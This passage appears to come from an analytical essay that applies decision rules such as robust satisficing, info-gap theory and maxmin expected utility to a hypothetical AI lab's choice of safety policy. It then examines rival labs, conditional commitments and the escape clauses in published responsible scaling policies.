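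The water study shows that the method can find weaknesses in a plan and ways to repair them, but it can't yet show that people who use the method get better results decades later. Mogensen and Thorstad note that existing evaluations look at how decision makers use and perceive the tools, because the long-run results aren't known yet. They conclude that the case for robust satisficing as a rule has to rest mostly on argument.

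### Why settle for good enough?

Robustness matters because the evidence is consistent with several estimates of the probabilities, and a policy that is best on one may be disastrous on another. Philosophers sometimes picture these estimates as the views of different members of a committee. The hypothetical lab's committee could have four members, who give Easy, Intermediate and Hard these percentage probabilities: 90/8/2, 50/35/15, 20/30/50 and 2/8/90.

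The committee needs a voting rule. The lab may choose any of the four policies if only one member has to think it best, but none of them if every member must agree. The lab could instead judge each policy by its lowest expected value on any member's estimate, which would favour Strict, but then a single extreme member would determine each policy's score. Mogensen and Thorstad object that all these rules give too much power to one or two members.

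They compare two rules that take every estimate into account. The management scholar Martin Starr proposed choosing the policy that is best on the largest share of the estimates. The lab picks the policy c with the largest value of μ(M_c), where M_c is the set of estimates on which c has the highest expected value and μ measures the size of a set. Robust satisficing replaces M_c with S_c, the set of estimates on which c's expected value reaches the floor. Starr's rule resembles an election in which each voter names one candidate, while robust satisficing resembles approval voting, in which voters may support every candidate they find acceptable.

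The table applies both rules to the four estimates, with a floor of 40. In the last column, a policy gets three points for each estimate that ranks it first, two for each second place, one for each third and none for each fourth.

| Policy | Estimates on which it is best | Estimates on which it reaches 40 | Ranking points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Trigger | 1 | 3 | **8** |
| Strict | 1 | **4** | 7 |
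| Halt | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Starr's rule produces a four-way tie, while robust satisficing selects Strict. A lab can care about robustness without satisficing by using Starr's rule, which ranks policies by how often they are the best. So anyone who recommends robust satisficing has to explain why "good enough" is a better test than "best". Simon's explanation, that people can't examine every option, doesn't apply here because the lab can compare all its policies.

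Mogensen and Thorstad find a better explanation in the theory of voting. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a mixture of carbon taxes and subsidies and 40% prefer a tax alone, so the mixture wins. If somebody then divides the mixture into two versions with slightly different subsidies, its supporters may split evenly, with 30% for each version, and the tax wins although most voters still oppose it. Under approval voting, most supporters of one version would also approve of the other, so the mixture would still win. A lab could easily have this problem under Starr's rule, because it can divide Strict into a dozen versions with different reviewers and deadlines.

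This protection depends on how the lab defines "good enough". If the floor is a fixed score, adding or removing one policy never changes whether another passes. But if the floor depends on regret, as it usually does in Robust Decision Making, changing the list of policies can change which ones pass. Suppose a policy passes when it comes within 30 points of the best score in each of the three original scenarios. Trigger and Strict both pass when Halt isn't on the list, but only Strict passes once Halt is added.

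Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed floor. Lempert and his colleagues defend regret by arguing that decision makers don't want their choices to look foolish later compared with the alternatives they rejected. Mogensen and Thorstad think avoiding the effect of extra options matters much more. They add that an outcome can be a catastrophe without being much worse than the best available one. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the Earth uninhabitable, we would call it a catastrophe even if we learned that nobody could have prevented it.

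That seems right for a lab deciding what to promise the public. A fixed floor makes it more likely that no policy will pass in every scenario, as happened with Unsolvable, but a lab should want to know if none does.

The voting argument shows that robust satisficing is better than Starr's rule in one important respect, but not that it is the best rule. Mogensen and Thorstad call this the strongest remaining obstacle. Other voting methods need no floor. The ranking method in the table selects Trigger instead of Strict, but it has its own weakness, because the two tie if the lab deletes Proceed from the list. Some other method might avoid both problems, so the case for "good enough" over "best" is incomplete.

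### Hidden probabilities

Robust satisficing is supposed to help when nobody can defend a single set of probabilities. But to say that a policy does well on most of the probability estimates, the lab has to measure what share of them that is, and this measure looks very much like a probability.

Savage argued that a person who gives a probability to each of several estimates must, to be consistent, average them into one. If the lab gives its four estimates equal weight, for example, the probability of Hard is 39%, and the expected value is 57.5 for Trigger and 57.2 for Strict. A critic could use this argument to say that the lab has had a definite set of probabilities all along and should choose Trigger.

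Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible reply to Savage's argument, which assumes that exactly one estimate on the committee is correct and that the lab doesn't know which. Some philosophers think incomplete evidence justifies only an imprecise opinion, which all the committee's estimates represent together. On this view, no single estimate can be the correct one, so the weight the lab gives an estimate isn't the probability that it's correct.

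They aren't sure how many people this will persuade. Supporters of Robust Decision Making often say that the probabilities are unknown, which suggests that correct probabilities exist. The reply also fails if the lab counts scenarios instead of estimates. Exactly one scenario is true, so a lab that gives each scenario the same weight is treating them as equally likely. In an early paper on robustness, Jonathan Rosenhead and colleagues noted that their rule, which counts acceptable outcomes, matches maximising expected value with equal probabilities if every acceptable outcome is worth 1 and every other outcome is worth 0.

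The objection is much weaker, and robust satisficing is easiest to defend, when one policy passes in every scenario on the list. With a floor between 21 and 40, Strict passes in Easy, Intermediate and Hard, so the lab doesn't have to count anything. It still has to judge which scenarios are realistic, but that takes less precision than choosing between 15% and 45%. When no policy passes in every scenario, the lab needs weights and should state them openly. Info-gap analysis, a related method, avoids weights by measuring how far the best estimate can be wrong before a policy may miss its floor.

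### Where a floor could come from

The lab's choice between Trigger and Strict can depend on whether its floor is 15 or 16, so it matters who sets the floor and why. Other dangerous industries have faced the same question.

Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe expect makers of large airliners to show that any single type of catastrophic system failure will occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. When they set this limit, airliners had been having roughly one serious accident per million hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them. The regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse, so they allowed one such accident per ten million hours and divided that rate among the hundred or so ways they assumed an aircraft could fail catastrophically.

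In its 1986 safety goals, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission said that an accident at a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying promptly in an accident, which was an added risk of about one in two million a year. The commission also uses a target of less than one damaged core per 10,000 years of reactor operation. With about 95 reactors running, a country that only just met this target would still have a core damaged about once a century. A risk limit for each AI lab would likewise allow a larger total risk if there were more labs.

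A risk limit restricts the probability of a catastrophe, whereas a floor in the running example sets a minimum score. But a lab can apply a risk limit within each difficulty scenario, for instance by requiring that a policy keep the chance of catastrophe below 1% in each of Easy, Intermediate and Hard. The lab would then have to estimate how well the policy works in each scenario, but not how likely the scenarios are.

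If labs borrowed existing limits, very few policies would pass. A 5% chance of extinction, the median estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, is about 0.5% a year when spread over a decade. That is about 10,000 times the nuclear figure for a nearby resident. Advanced AI might prevent far more deaths than a new power station would, which is a reason for a looser limit, but extinction would kill everyone at once and leave nobody to learn from the accident, which is a reason for a stricter one. Labs also lack the records of component failures that let engineers check a very small probability, so a lab that claimed a risk of one in a billion would have no good way to support it.

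Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses a more flexible system that could suit a lab better. It generally treats a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, a company must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The upper limit works like a floor, and the duty to keep improving stops a company from settling for the first option that passes. In the running example, a lab could rule out every policy that misses its floor and then weigh costs and benefits among the rest. However, a risk of 0.5% a year is fifty times the British upper limit.

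Legislators could set the floor for AI too. A lab couldn't lower a legal floor after a disappointing test, and competitors in the same country would have to meet it. But legislators would need some basis for choosing its level, and the vague standards common in safety law, such as a duty to take reasonable care, leave much of that choice to companies and courts.

The remaining option is to ask the people who would bear the risk, as Haggstrom proposes. A lab or a government could start with panels of randomly chosen citizens, who would hear from experts and then say how much risk they would accept for which benefits. Their answers would probably depend on how the organisers described those benefits, since in Jones's calculations longer lives justify far more risk than wealth alone. A majority could also accept a risk that a large minority rejects, and future generations can't vote. Still,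 asking a panel has one clear advantage over letting the lab set its own floor, because most panel members would have no shares in the company.

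## Allowing for error in the probabilities

A lab that sets a floor for every scenario ignores its views about which scenarios are likely. A lab could instead keep its estimate that Hard has a 15% probability and use info-gap theory to find how wrong that number can be before each policy becomes unacceptable. Other methods replace the single estimate with a range, or give the worst case extra weight.

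### How large an error can a policy survive?

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed info-gap theory for problems in which people have a best estimate but don't know how far off it might be. *Evidence and uncertainty* (Ben-Haim, 2024) builds the analysis from a best estimate, a family of sets around it, a required outcome and a function that measures robustness.

The hypothetical lab's best estimate is 50% for Easy, 35% for Intermediate and 15% for Hard. The set U(h) contains every combination of probabilities that differs from this estimate by no more than h. When h is zero, the set contains only the estimate. As h grows, so does the set, and each set includes all the smaller ones. The lab doesn't need to know how large h really is. It names r, the lowest expected value it can accept, and calculates the robustness of each policy c,

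ĥ(c, r) = max { h : min over p in U(h) of EV(c, p) ≥ r }.

A policy's robustness is the largest error in the probabilities at which its expected value is still certain to be at least r. The lab picks the policy with the largest robustness.

Suppose the probability of Hard may be wrong by up to h in either direction, while the probabilities of Easy and Intermediate stay in the ratio 10:7. Trigger and Strict both do worse as Hard becomes more likely, so the danger is in underestimating its probability. Trigger's lowest expected value is 73.5 − 68.8h, and Strict's is 63.75 − 27.9h. If the lab requires an expected value of at least 60, Trigger meets the requirement for errors up to 13.5/68.8, or about 0.20, and Strict for errors up to 3.75/27.9, or about 0.13. Trigger therefore meets it until Hard's probability passes about 35%, and Strict until it passes about 28%.

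| Required expected value | Proceed | Trigger | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | – | **0.05** | – |
| 60 | 0.05 | **0.20** | 0.13 |
| 55 | 0.12 | 0.27 | **0.31** |
| 50 | 0.19 | 0.34 | **0.49** |
| 40 | 0.32 | 0.49 | **Any error** |

A dash means the policy misses the requirement even if the estimate is exactly right. Halt's expected value is 29.5, so it misses all five requirements. Strict meets a requirement of 40 whatever the probabilities are, because 40 is its lowest score in any scenario.

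Trigger and Strict are equally robust when the requirement is about 57, which is the expected value of both policies at the switching point between them, a 39% probability of Hard. A lab that needs more than 57 should choose Trigger, and a lab that needs less should choose Strict. Ben-Haim calls this preference reversal, and his *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult* (2012) illustrates it with a choice between a familiar technology and a new one that looks better but is less well understood. The new technology may be worth the gamble, but only if the familiar one doesn't reliably meet the need.

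A requirement of 60 sounds more demanding than one of 50, but it leads to the less cautious policy. The requirement also applies to an average across scenarios rather than to each scenario, so Trigger can meet it and still score 15 if Hard turns out to be true. A lab that uses info-gap should therefore publish the whole table, because it could have picked a single row to suit the policy it wanted.

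### Windfalls

The theory also measures how wrong the estimate must be before something much better than expected becomes possible. If w is the hoped-for outcome, the opportuneness function is

β(c, w) = min { h : max over p in U(h) of EV(c, p) ≥ w }.

A small number is good here because a policy then needs only a small favourable error to reach an expected value of 80. Trigger can reach 80 if the lab has overestimated Hard's probability by about 0.09. If the probabilities of Easy and Intermediate stay in the ratio 10:7, none of the other three policies can reach 80, whatever Hard's probability is.

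Robustness and opportuneness can favour different policies. When the lab requires 50, Strict is more robust but Trigger offers a better chance of a windfall. When it requires 60, Trigger is better on both. Ben-Haim suggests using opportuneness to break ties between equally robust options, or giving up a little robustness for a much better chance of a windfall. A lab guarding against catastrophe should probably use opportuneness only to break ties.

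In the 2024 paper, Ben-Haim also treats a surprisingly bad result as a kind of windfall, because it reveals a mistake in people's understanding. By this measure, any change that makes a decision more robust makes it less informative. The idea suits a small test whose failure would do little harm, but it hardly suits the release of a powerful model.

### The Sumatran rhino

Regan, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2005), in *Robust Decision-Making under Severe Uncertainty for Conservation Management*, applied the method to expected values in much the same way. An analysis from the 1980s had favoured captive breeding for Sumatran rhinos. The programme did not increase their numbers, and capturing the animals harmed at least some of the wild populations.

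Regan and colleagues built a simplified version of the decision, with invented but reasonable numbers. They considered four threats: poaching, loss of habitat, disease, and demographic accidents, the runs of bad luck that can wipe out a small population. Overall, captive breeding gave a population a 19.5% chance of surviving for 30 years, compared with 14% for a new reserve and 9.5% for moving the animals. But there was a 50% probability that demographic accidents were the real threat, and in that case captive breeding gave only a 1% chance. The team then let every probability and survival chance be wrong by up to the same fraction.

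The philosopher Sprenger (2012), in *Environmental Risk Analysis*, concludes that this approach would have led to a different decision, because captive breeding is best only if the errors are small. The numbers give this limited support, since the new reserve becomes the more robust choice only if conservationists will accept a survival chance below about 7%, and the errors at that point are about 41%. If they require a 12% chance, captive breeding tolerates errors of about 22% and the reserve only 11%.

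Regan and colleagues list other possible reasons for the failure. The original analysis may have missed a threat, or several threats may have struck at once. The estimates may also have been right and the rhinos unlucky. The case illustrates the method well, but it doesn't show that the method would have saved the rhinos.

### Is info-gap just maximin?

Ben-Haim's 2006 book described info-gap as radically different from all existing theories of decision under uncertainty. The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has disputed this for years, and proved in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (2007) that info-gap is a special case of maximin.

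The proof turns the problem into a game. The lab names a policy and an error size h, and an opponent then picks the worst probabilities within h of the estimate. The lab scores h if the policy still meets the requirement and zero otherwise. With a requirement of 50, the lab can guarantee itself a score of at most 0.49, which it does by naming Strict and an h of 0.49. The maximin solution of this game is therefore the same as the info-gap answer.

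Ben-Haim replies that the two methods measure different things. Maximin judges a policy by how bad its worst case is, so the analyst must know what the worst case could be. Info-gap measures how wrong the analyst's models can be before the outcome becomes unacceptable, which makes sense even when nobody can put a limit on the error. The two methods sometimes recommend different policies.

Sniedovich is right about the mathematics, and the proof refutes the claim that info-gap is radically new. But info-gap still differs from applying maximin to the lab's original table, because the score in the proof's game is the size of the error, not the outcome for the world. Maximin on the original table always selects Strict, whereas info-gap selects Trigger if the lab requires 60. A lab can reasonably want the kind of answer info-gap gives, even if mathematicians classify it as a form of maximin.

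### Searching around a poor estimate

Sniedovich's other criticism is more serious. Info-gap tests a policy against values further and further from the best estimate until the policy fails, and does not test it beyond that point. Enlarging the full range of possibilities therefore leaves the answer unchanged, as long as the range already included the point of failure. Sniedovich (2011), in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, calls the unexamined area a "No Man's Land". If the estimate is little more than a guess, the truth could easily lie there.

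The running example can show the problem once Halt is a serious option. If the lab requires an expected value of 45, Strict achieves it whenever the probability of Hard is 82% or less, and Halt whenever it is 58% or more. Strict succeeds over about twice as much of the range. But if the lab's best estimate were 80%, info-gap would select Halt, which tolerates an error of 22 percentage points compared with 2 for Strict. That is sensible if the lab has good evidence for a figure near 80%, but if the figure is a guess, the preference for Halt has no more support than the guess does.

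Ben-Haim denies that the theory is only local. He argues that a policy with large robustness will perform acceptably over a wide area, and that a lab should have little confidence in a policy with small robustness. This fairly describes what robustness means for a single policy, but it doesn't answer the objection about ranking, since a policy with small robustness around one estimate may be acceptable almost everywhere else.

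Sprenger thinks info-gap improves on maximising expected value, but accepts that it is a local analysis and would not use it where the initial estimate may be badly wrong. Hayes, Barry and colleagues raised the same concern in *Severe uncertainty and info‐gap decision theory* (2013), a review of info-gap's use in ecology. They also found that ecologists mostly allowed for errors in a model's inputs but ignored the possibility that the model itself was wrong. A lab could make the same mistake by allowing for error in the probability of Hard without asking whether Trigger's score of 15 in that scenario is right.

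Two further concerns in the review are that analysts choose the shape of the error sets arbitrarily and bring in judgements of plausibility as they go along. In the running example, the shape makes little difference to the ranking. If the lab measures errors as a fraction of each probability, as Regan and colleagues did, the requirement at which Strict overtakes Trigger moves only from 57.1 to 57.8. But the shape greatly changes the robustness figures. With a requirement of 60, Trigger tolerates errors of 82% under this measure, though an error of that size raises Hard's probability only from 15% to 27%.

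Judgements of plausibility are harder to avoid. Someone has to decide whether a tolerance of 0.34 is enough. Ben-Haim calls this a delicate judgement, made by comparing similar cases or by considering how severe a failure would be. Either way, the lab needs some idea of how likely an error of that size is, which is the kind of knowledge the theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

The objection about poor estimates doesn't apply to the choice between Trigger and Strict, though. If the lab requires 50, Trigger meets that requirement up to a 49% probability of Hard, and Strict meets it up to 64%. Strict succeeds wherever Trigger does, so it is more robust whether the lab's estimate is 5% or 45%. This supports Ben-Haim's claim that the more robust option is often more likely to succeed, even when nobody knows the probabilities. The lab could publish the two limits without an estimate, and critics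 could then argue about whether the true probability might be above 49%. Info-gap is most trustworthy in cases like this, where the answer hardly depends on the estimate.

The choice of method may matter less in practice than the dispute suggests. In a comparison that Ben-Haim cites, Jim Hall and colleagues applied both info-gap and Robust Decision Making to greenhouse gas policy and got broadly similar recommendations.

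### Ellsberg's urn

Info-gap doesn't specify how large the error in the probabilities could be, whereas many economists start with a range of probabilities consistent with the evidence. Much of their interest in this approach comes from a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, published in 1961.

An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random. Most people would rather win a prize if the ball is red than if it is black. But they would also rather win if it is black or yellow than if it is red or yellow.

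No single set of probabilities fits both choices. The first choice implies that black is less likely than red. Both bets in the second pair win on yellow, so the second choice implies that black is more likely than red. Together, the choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle, under which the shared prize on yellow should make no difference.

People seem to show ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds. They know that red has a one-in-three chance and black or yellow a two-in-three chance, but the chances for the other two bets depend on the unknown mixture. Ordinary risk aversion can't explain the choices, because the prize is the same in all four bets.

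The statistician Howard Raiffa pointed out that people have no need to avoid the unknown balls, because they can remove the ambiguity by tossing a coin to decide between black and yellow. Whatever the mixture, this gives them the same one-in-three chance as red. A lab can't do this so easily. Someone betting on the urn may choose either unknown colour, but a lab that adopts Trigger is exposed to the chance that alignment is hard, and it has no equally good policy that gains when Trigger loses. Halt gains in Hard, but it gives up far too much in the other scenarios.

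### Using a range of probabilities

In 1989, the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, proposed a rule that explains Ellsberg's choices. The decision maker has a set P of probabilities and gives each policy the lowest expected value it has under any of them,

V(c) = min over p in P of EV(c, p),

then picks the policy with the highest V. In Ellsberg's urn, black's probability may be anywhere from zero to two thirds. Red has a guaranteed chance of one third, and black has none. Black or yellow has a guaranteed chance of two thirds, compared with one third for red or yellow. The rule therefore agrees with most people in both choices.

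Suppose the lab thinks Hard could have any probability from 5% to 50%, with the other scenarios still in the ratio 10:7. The lowest expected values are 37.6 for Proceed, 49.4 for Trigger, 54.0 for Strict and 25.9 for Halt, so the lab should choose Strict. If the range ended at 30%, Trigger's lowest expected value would be 63.2 and Strict's 59.6, so the lab should choose Trigger. Only the top of the range affects the choice between these two policies, because both do worst when Hard is most likely.

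This rule becomes expected value if the range shrinks to a single estimate, and maximin if the range includes every possible combination of probabilities, because for each policy some combination puts all the weight on its worst scenario. The calculation is closely related to info-gap. A lab using Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule decides how wide the range is and finds the expected value it can guarantee, whereas a lab using Ben-Haim's info-gap decides what expected value it needs and finds how wide the range can be.

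Like Savage, Gilboa and Schmeidler derived their rule from axioms about preferences. The classical independence axiom says that if a person prefers f to g, mixing both with the same third option should not change that preference. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option has the same outcome in every scenario. If its outcome varies, mixing can provide a hedge, as Raiffa's coin toss does when it combines black with yellow. A person who dislikes ambiguity may then prefer the mixture with g, if the third option hedges g but not f. A third option with the same outcome in every scenario hedges neither, so it gives them no reason to change their preference.

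A range of probabilities can also show which conclusions hold throughout that range. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* distinguishes a choice that is at least as good under every probability in the set from one whose lowest expected value is better. Trigger beats both Proceed and Halt at every probability of Hard between 5% and 50%, so the lab can reject those two without deciding how cautious to be. Trigger beats Strict only below 39%, so preferring Strict depends on the lab's attitude to ambiguity, and informed people could disagree.

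The rule lets a single extreme adviser decide the result, as in the earlier example of a four-member committee. The lab could exclude estimates it doesn't find credible, but a lab that wants Trigger would then have an incentive to dismiss every estimate above 39%. Helgeson lists other theories that give the estimates different weights, which reduces the influence of one extreme adviser but requires the lab to defend the weights.

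### Mixing expected value with the worst case

A simpler compromise keeps the best estimate and adds some weight for the worst outcome. If λ is the weight on the worst case, a policy's score is

(1 − λ) × EV(c) + λ × min over s of w(c, s).

Ellsberg suggested a rule of this kind, which puts less weight on the estimate when people have less confidence in it. If λ is the weight on the worst case, Trigger scores 73.5 − 58.5λ and Strict scores 63.75 − 23.75λ. The scores are equal when λ is 9.75/34.75, so Strict scores higher once the worst case gets more than about 28% of the weight.

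Both policies have their worst outcome in Hard, so putting weight on the worst case has the same effect as making Hard more likely. A weight of 28% raises its probability from 15% to 39%, which is the usual switching point. The rule is a special case of Gilboa and Schmeidler's, where the set of probabilities contains every combination that gives the best estimate a share of 1 − λ and distributes the remaining λ among the scenarios in any way.

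Mixing has one practical advantage over a fixed range because it takes account of good news about the best estimate. If the lab's estimate for Hard falls from 15% to 5%, the weight Strict needs to win rises from 28% to about 36%. With a fixed range of 5% to 50%, the same news would change nothing unless it also lowered the top of the range.

But as with maximin, hopeless scenarios distort the rule's results. Suppose the lab adds Unsolvable and gives it a probability of zero. The expected values stay the same, but the worst scores fall to 0 for Trigger, 2 for Strict and 10 for Halt. The rule then favors Trigger until the worst case gets about 81% of the weight, and Halt after that. Adding a scenario that the lab considers impossible has therefore ruled out Strict, the compromise policy. The lab can again avoid this by counting only realistic scenarios.

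Leonid Hurwicz's version, which *Plausible Priors* includes among the models that use several probabilities, takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected values across a range of probabilities. For the range of 5% to 50%, Strict wins only if the lowest value gets more than about 75% of the weight. The 28% and 75% thresholds describe the same amount of caution about Hard, so the public can learn little from a lab's weight unless the lab also says which values it is mixing.

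### Plans that change halfway

Critics object that these rules can lead people to make a plan and then abandon it, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Ellsberg's urn shows how this could affect a lab.

Suppose exactly one of three threats to a new model is real. The probability that it is theft is one third, and misuse and sabotage share the other two thirds in an unknown proportion. The lab can adopt only two safeguards. It has already chosen one against misuse, and the other can protect against either theft or sabotage. Choosing sabotage gives the lab exactly a two-thirds chance of being protected against the real threat, while choosing theft gives it a chance anywhere from one third to one. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, the lab should choose sabotage.

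Before the lab installs the second safeguard, an investigation rules out misuse. The lab updates every estimate in its set, which puts the probability of theft between one third and one, and that of sabotage between zero and two thirds. Under its rule, the lab now prefers protection against theft, so it abandons its plan. If the investigation had found that misuse was the real threat, the second safeguard would have made no difference. The lab therefore knew from the beginning that it would want to change its mind in the only case where the choice mattered.

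Changing course could waste money and make the lab's promises less credible. The lab might even refuse a free investigation, because it can guarantee a two-thirds chance of having the right safeguard without investigating, but only a one-third chance if it investigates and then follows the rule. A lab that maximises expected value with a single set of probabilities never has this reason to avoid evidence, because it still prefers its original plan after updating those probabilities.

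One remedy is to choose a complete plan at the beginning and follow it. The lab keeps its two-thirds guarantee, but after the investigation it has to install a safeguard that its own rule no longer recommends. Another remedy is to predict the later choice and plan around it, which is more realistic but can lead the lab to avoid useful evidence. A third is to use a set of probabilities with a particular structure, which the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed in 2003 removes the conflict. But the lab may have to enlarge its set to get that structure, and it may then treat known odds, such as the two-thirds chance of misuse or sabotage, as uncertain.

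A lab choosing only between Trigger and Strict avoids this problem. Both options do worse when Hard is more likely, so the top of the range is the worst case for both, before and after a test of known reliability. If the range is 5% to 50%, the lab acts throughout as if Hard had started at 50%, and its plans are consistent. The problem can arise when different options are vulnerable to different errors, as with theft and sabotage. Before publishing a promise, a lab with such options should work out what its rule will recommend after each possible test result.

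## When rival labs do not follow the same rule

So far, the running example has assumed that rival labs adopt comparable rules. If they race instead, a rival may build a dangerous system that a cautious lab refuses to build. The table gives invented scores for that case.

| Policy | Easy | Intermediate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 95 | 35 | 0 |
| Trigger | 80 | 55 | 8 |
| Strict | 50 | 40 | 10 |
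| Halt | 15 | 15 | 5 |

Halt loses the most when rival labs don't follow the same rule. It used to score 60 in Hard because it gave researchers time to find the hidden failures, but when only one lab halts, the others use up that time. Trigger and Strict now both dominate it. Strict loses 30 points in Hard for a similar reason, since a safety argument at one lab doesn't check the models at another.

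Strict was the only policy that scored at least 35 in every scenario. When rival labs do not follow the same rule, no policy does, because none scores above 10 in Hard. Strict protected the lab if it was wrong about alignment, but only if the other labs were careful too.

With the lab's original probabilities, Trigger has the highest expected value at about 60.5, just ahead of Proceed at 59.8. Strict is far behind at 40.5. If the probabilities of Easy and Intermediate stay in the ratio 10:7, the lab should switch from Trigger to Strict only when the probability of Hard passes about 92%, compared with 39% before. Strict's advantage over Trigger in Hard has shrunk from 25 points to 2.

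### Six states instead of three

The lab doesn't know whether its rivals will match its caution or race, so each of the three difficulty scenarios splits into two, giving six possible states. The table shows the regrets.

| Policy | Easy, matched | Intermediate, matched | Hard, matched | Easy, racing | Intermediate, racing | Hard, racing | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 35 | 60 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 60 |
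| Trigger | 10 | 0 | 45 | 15 | 0 | 2 | 45 |
| Strict | 30 | 10 | 20 | 45 | 15 | 0 | 45 |
| Halt | 80 | 45 | 0 | 80 | 40 | 5 | 80 |
| Strict if matched, Trigger if not | 30 | 10 | 20 | 15 | 0 | 2 | **30** |

Trigger and Strict tie at 45 for opposite reasons. Trigger is too lax if alignment is hard and the rivals would have been careful too. Strict gives up too much if alignment is easy and the rivals race ahead. The last row is a conditional commitment, which binds only if a stated condition holds. It avoids both mistakes.

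Under Trigger, the lab still scores only 8 if alignment is hard and its rivals race, which is below the floor. Minimax regret also doesn't determine how far the lab may relax. A promise to be strict if rivals match and to fall back to Proceed otherwise has the same largest regret as Trigger, 30, because that regret comes from the case where rivals match. To choose between them, the lab would have to compare the regrets when rivals race, where the largest is 15 for Trigger and 20 for Proceed.

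The conditional promise is less attractive on expected value. At the lab's original probabilities, Trigger beats Strict by nearly 10 points even when rivals match, so a lab that expected its promise not to influence them would adopt Trigger. The conditional promise does better if the lab thinks Hard is more than 39% likely, or if the promise makes rivals about four times as likely to match, for instance from a 10% chance to 40%.

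### Seeing rivals and convincing them

To keep a conditional promise, the lab has to know what its rivals are doing, and a mistake in either direction can cancel the promise's whole advantage. If the lab thinks its rivals are matching when they are racing, it adopts Strict and may face a regret of 45 in Easy. If it makes the opposite mistake, it adopts Trigger and may face a regret of 45 in Hard.

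Recent experience suggests that such errors would be common. Anthropic's scaling policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. One way to meet it is for the company to observe or expect progress at twice the earlier pace. In August 2026 Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, saw the private data, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models might plausibly have crossed the threshold by July. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. If evaluators with access to private data can't settle whether one lab has crossed the threshold, its rivals have little hope of settling it without that access.

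Labs also have a motive to withhold information from each other. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

One remedy, which Amodei (2026) proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, is for every frontier lab to give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, as banks sometimes do for their supervisors. He considers this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and Anthropic committed to it without waiting for its rivals. In the same month, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Donald Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

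The promise can also influence rivals only if they believe it. They will readily believe that the lab will fall back to Trigger if they race, because Trigger then scores better than Strict on almost any estimate. The promise to follow Strict if they match is harder to believe. A rival that knows the lab puts the probability of Hard at 15% can work out that the lab would prefer Trigger even if rivals match, and will expect it to find an excuse to switch. Rivals will believe the promise on its own only if they think the lab puts that probability above 39%. Otherwise the lab needs a contract, a bond or a law that penalizes it for breaking its word.

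Two labs could also make the same conditional promise and each wait for the other to act first. *Coordinated Pausing* examines a scheme that would avoid this, in which all the labs pause when one of them discovers dangerous capabilities. Amodei warns that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support.

### Escape clauses

METR anticipated careless rivals when it helped design the first scaling policies. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes an escape clause under which a developer may in some cases keep scaling past its own limits if it believes the risks from other developers' scaling are unacceptably high. The developer must first have exhausted other ways of preventing those risks, including intensive campaigning for regulation. It must also tell its employees, board and state authorities that its scaling is no longer safe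 and that its own systems are part of an immediate danger. Requiring this admission is a good idea because few companies would make it lightly.

Anthropic's first policy had a narrower exception, for an "extreme emergency" such as a clearly bad actor scaling recklessly towards global catastrophe. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the second version extended the exception to any rival that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

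The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* let the company adjust its safeguards if another developer released or developed a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI first had to confirm rigorously that this had happened, and could then change safeguards only in the relevant capability area. It had to judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they were. Unlike METR's clause, the provision didn't require OpenAI to describe its own system as unsafe. Fortune (2025) reported that the provision drew criticism when it appeared.

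Requiring a lab to keep stronger safeguards than its rival is a weak limit if the rival has almost none. On a hypothetical safeguard scale from 0 to 100, if a rival released a system at 20, OpenAI could have gone from 80 to 21 and still met that condition. The main limit therefore had to come from the judgement about overall risk.

### Anthropic's Appendix A

Anthropic's older policies set demanding safeguards that the company could relax if rivals didn't keep up. In 2026 it reversed this order, arguing that pausing alone might only let less careful labs take the lead. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, starts with less demanding safeguards and promises more in three situations, which Appendix A describes.

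| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, now or soon, can make strong arguments that the risk is contained | To meet or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed |
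| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, and a close race with even one careless competitor is neither of them. The company would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but that leaves the decision open in the situation that the argument about rivals concerns.

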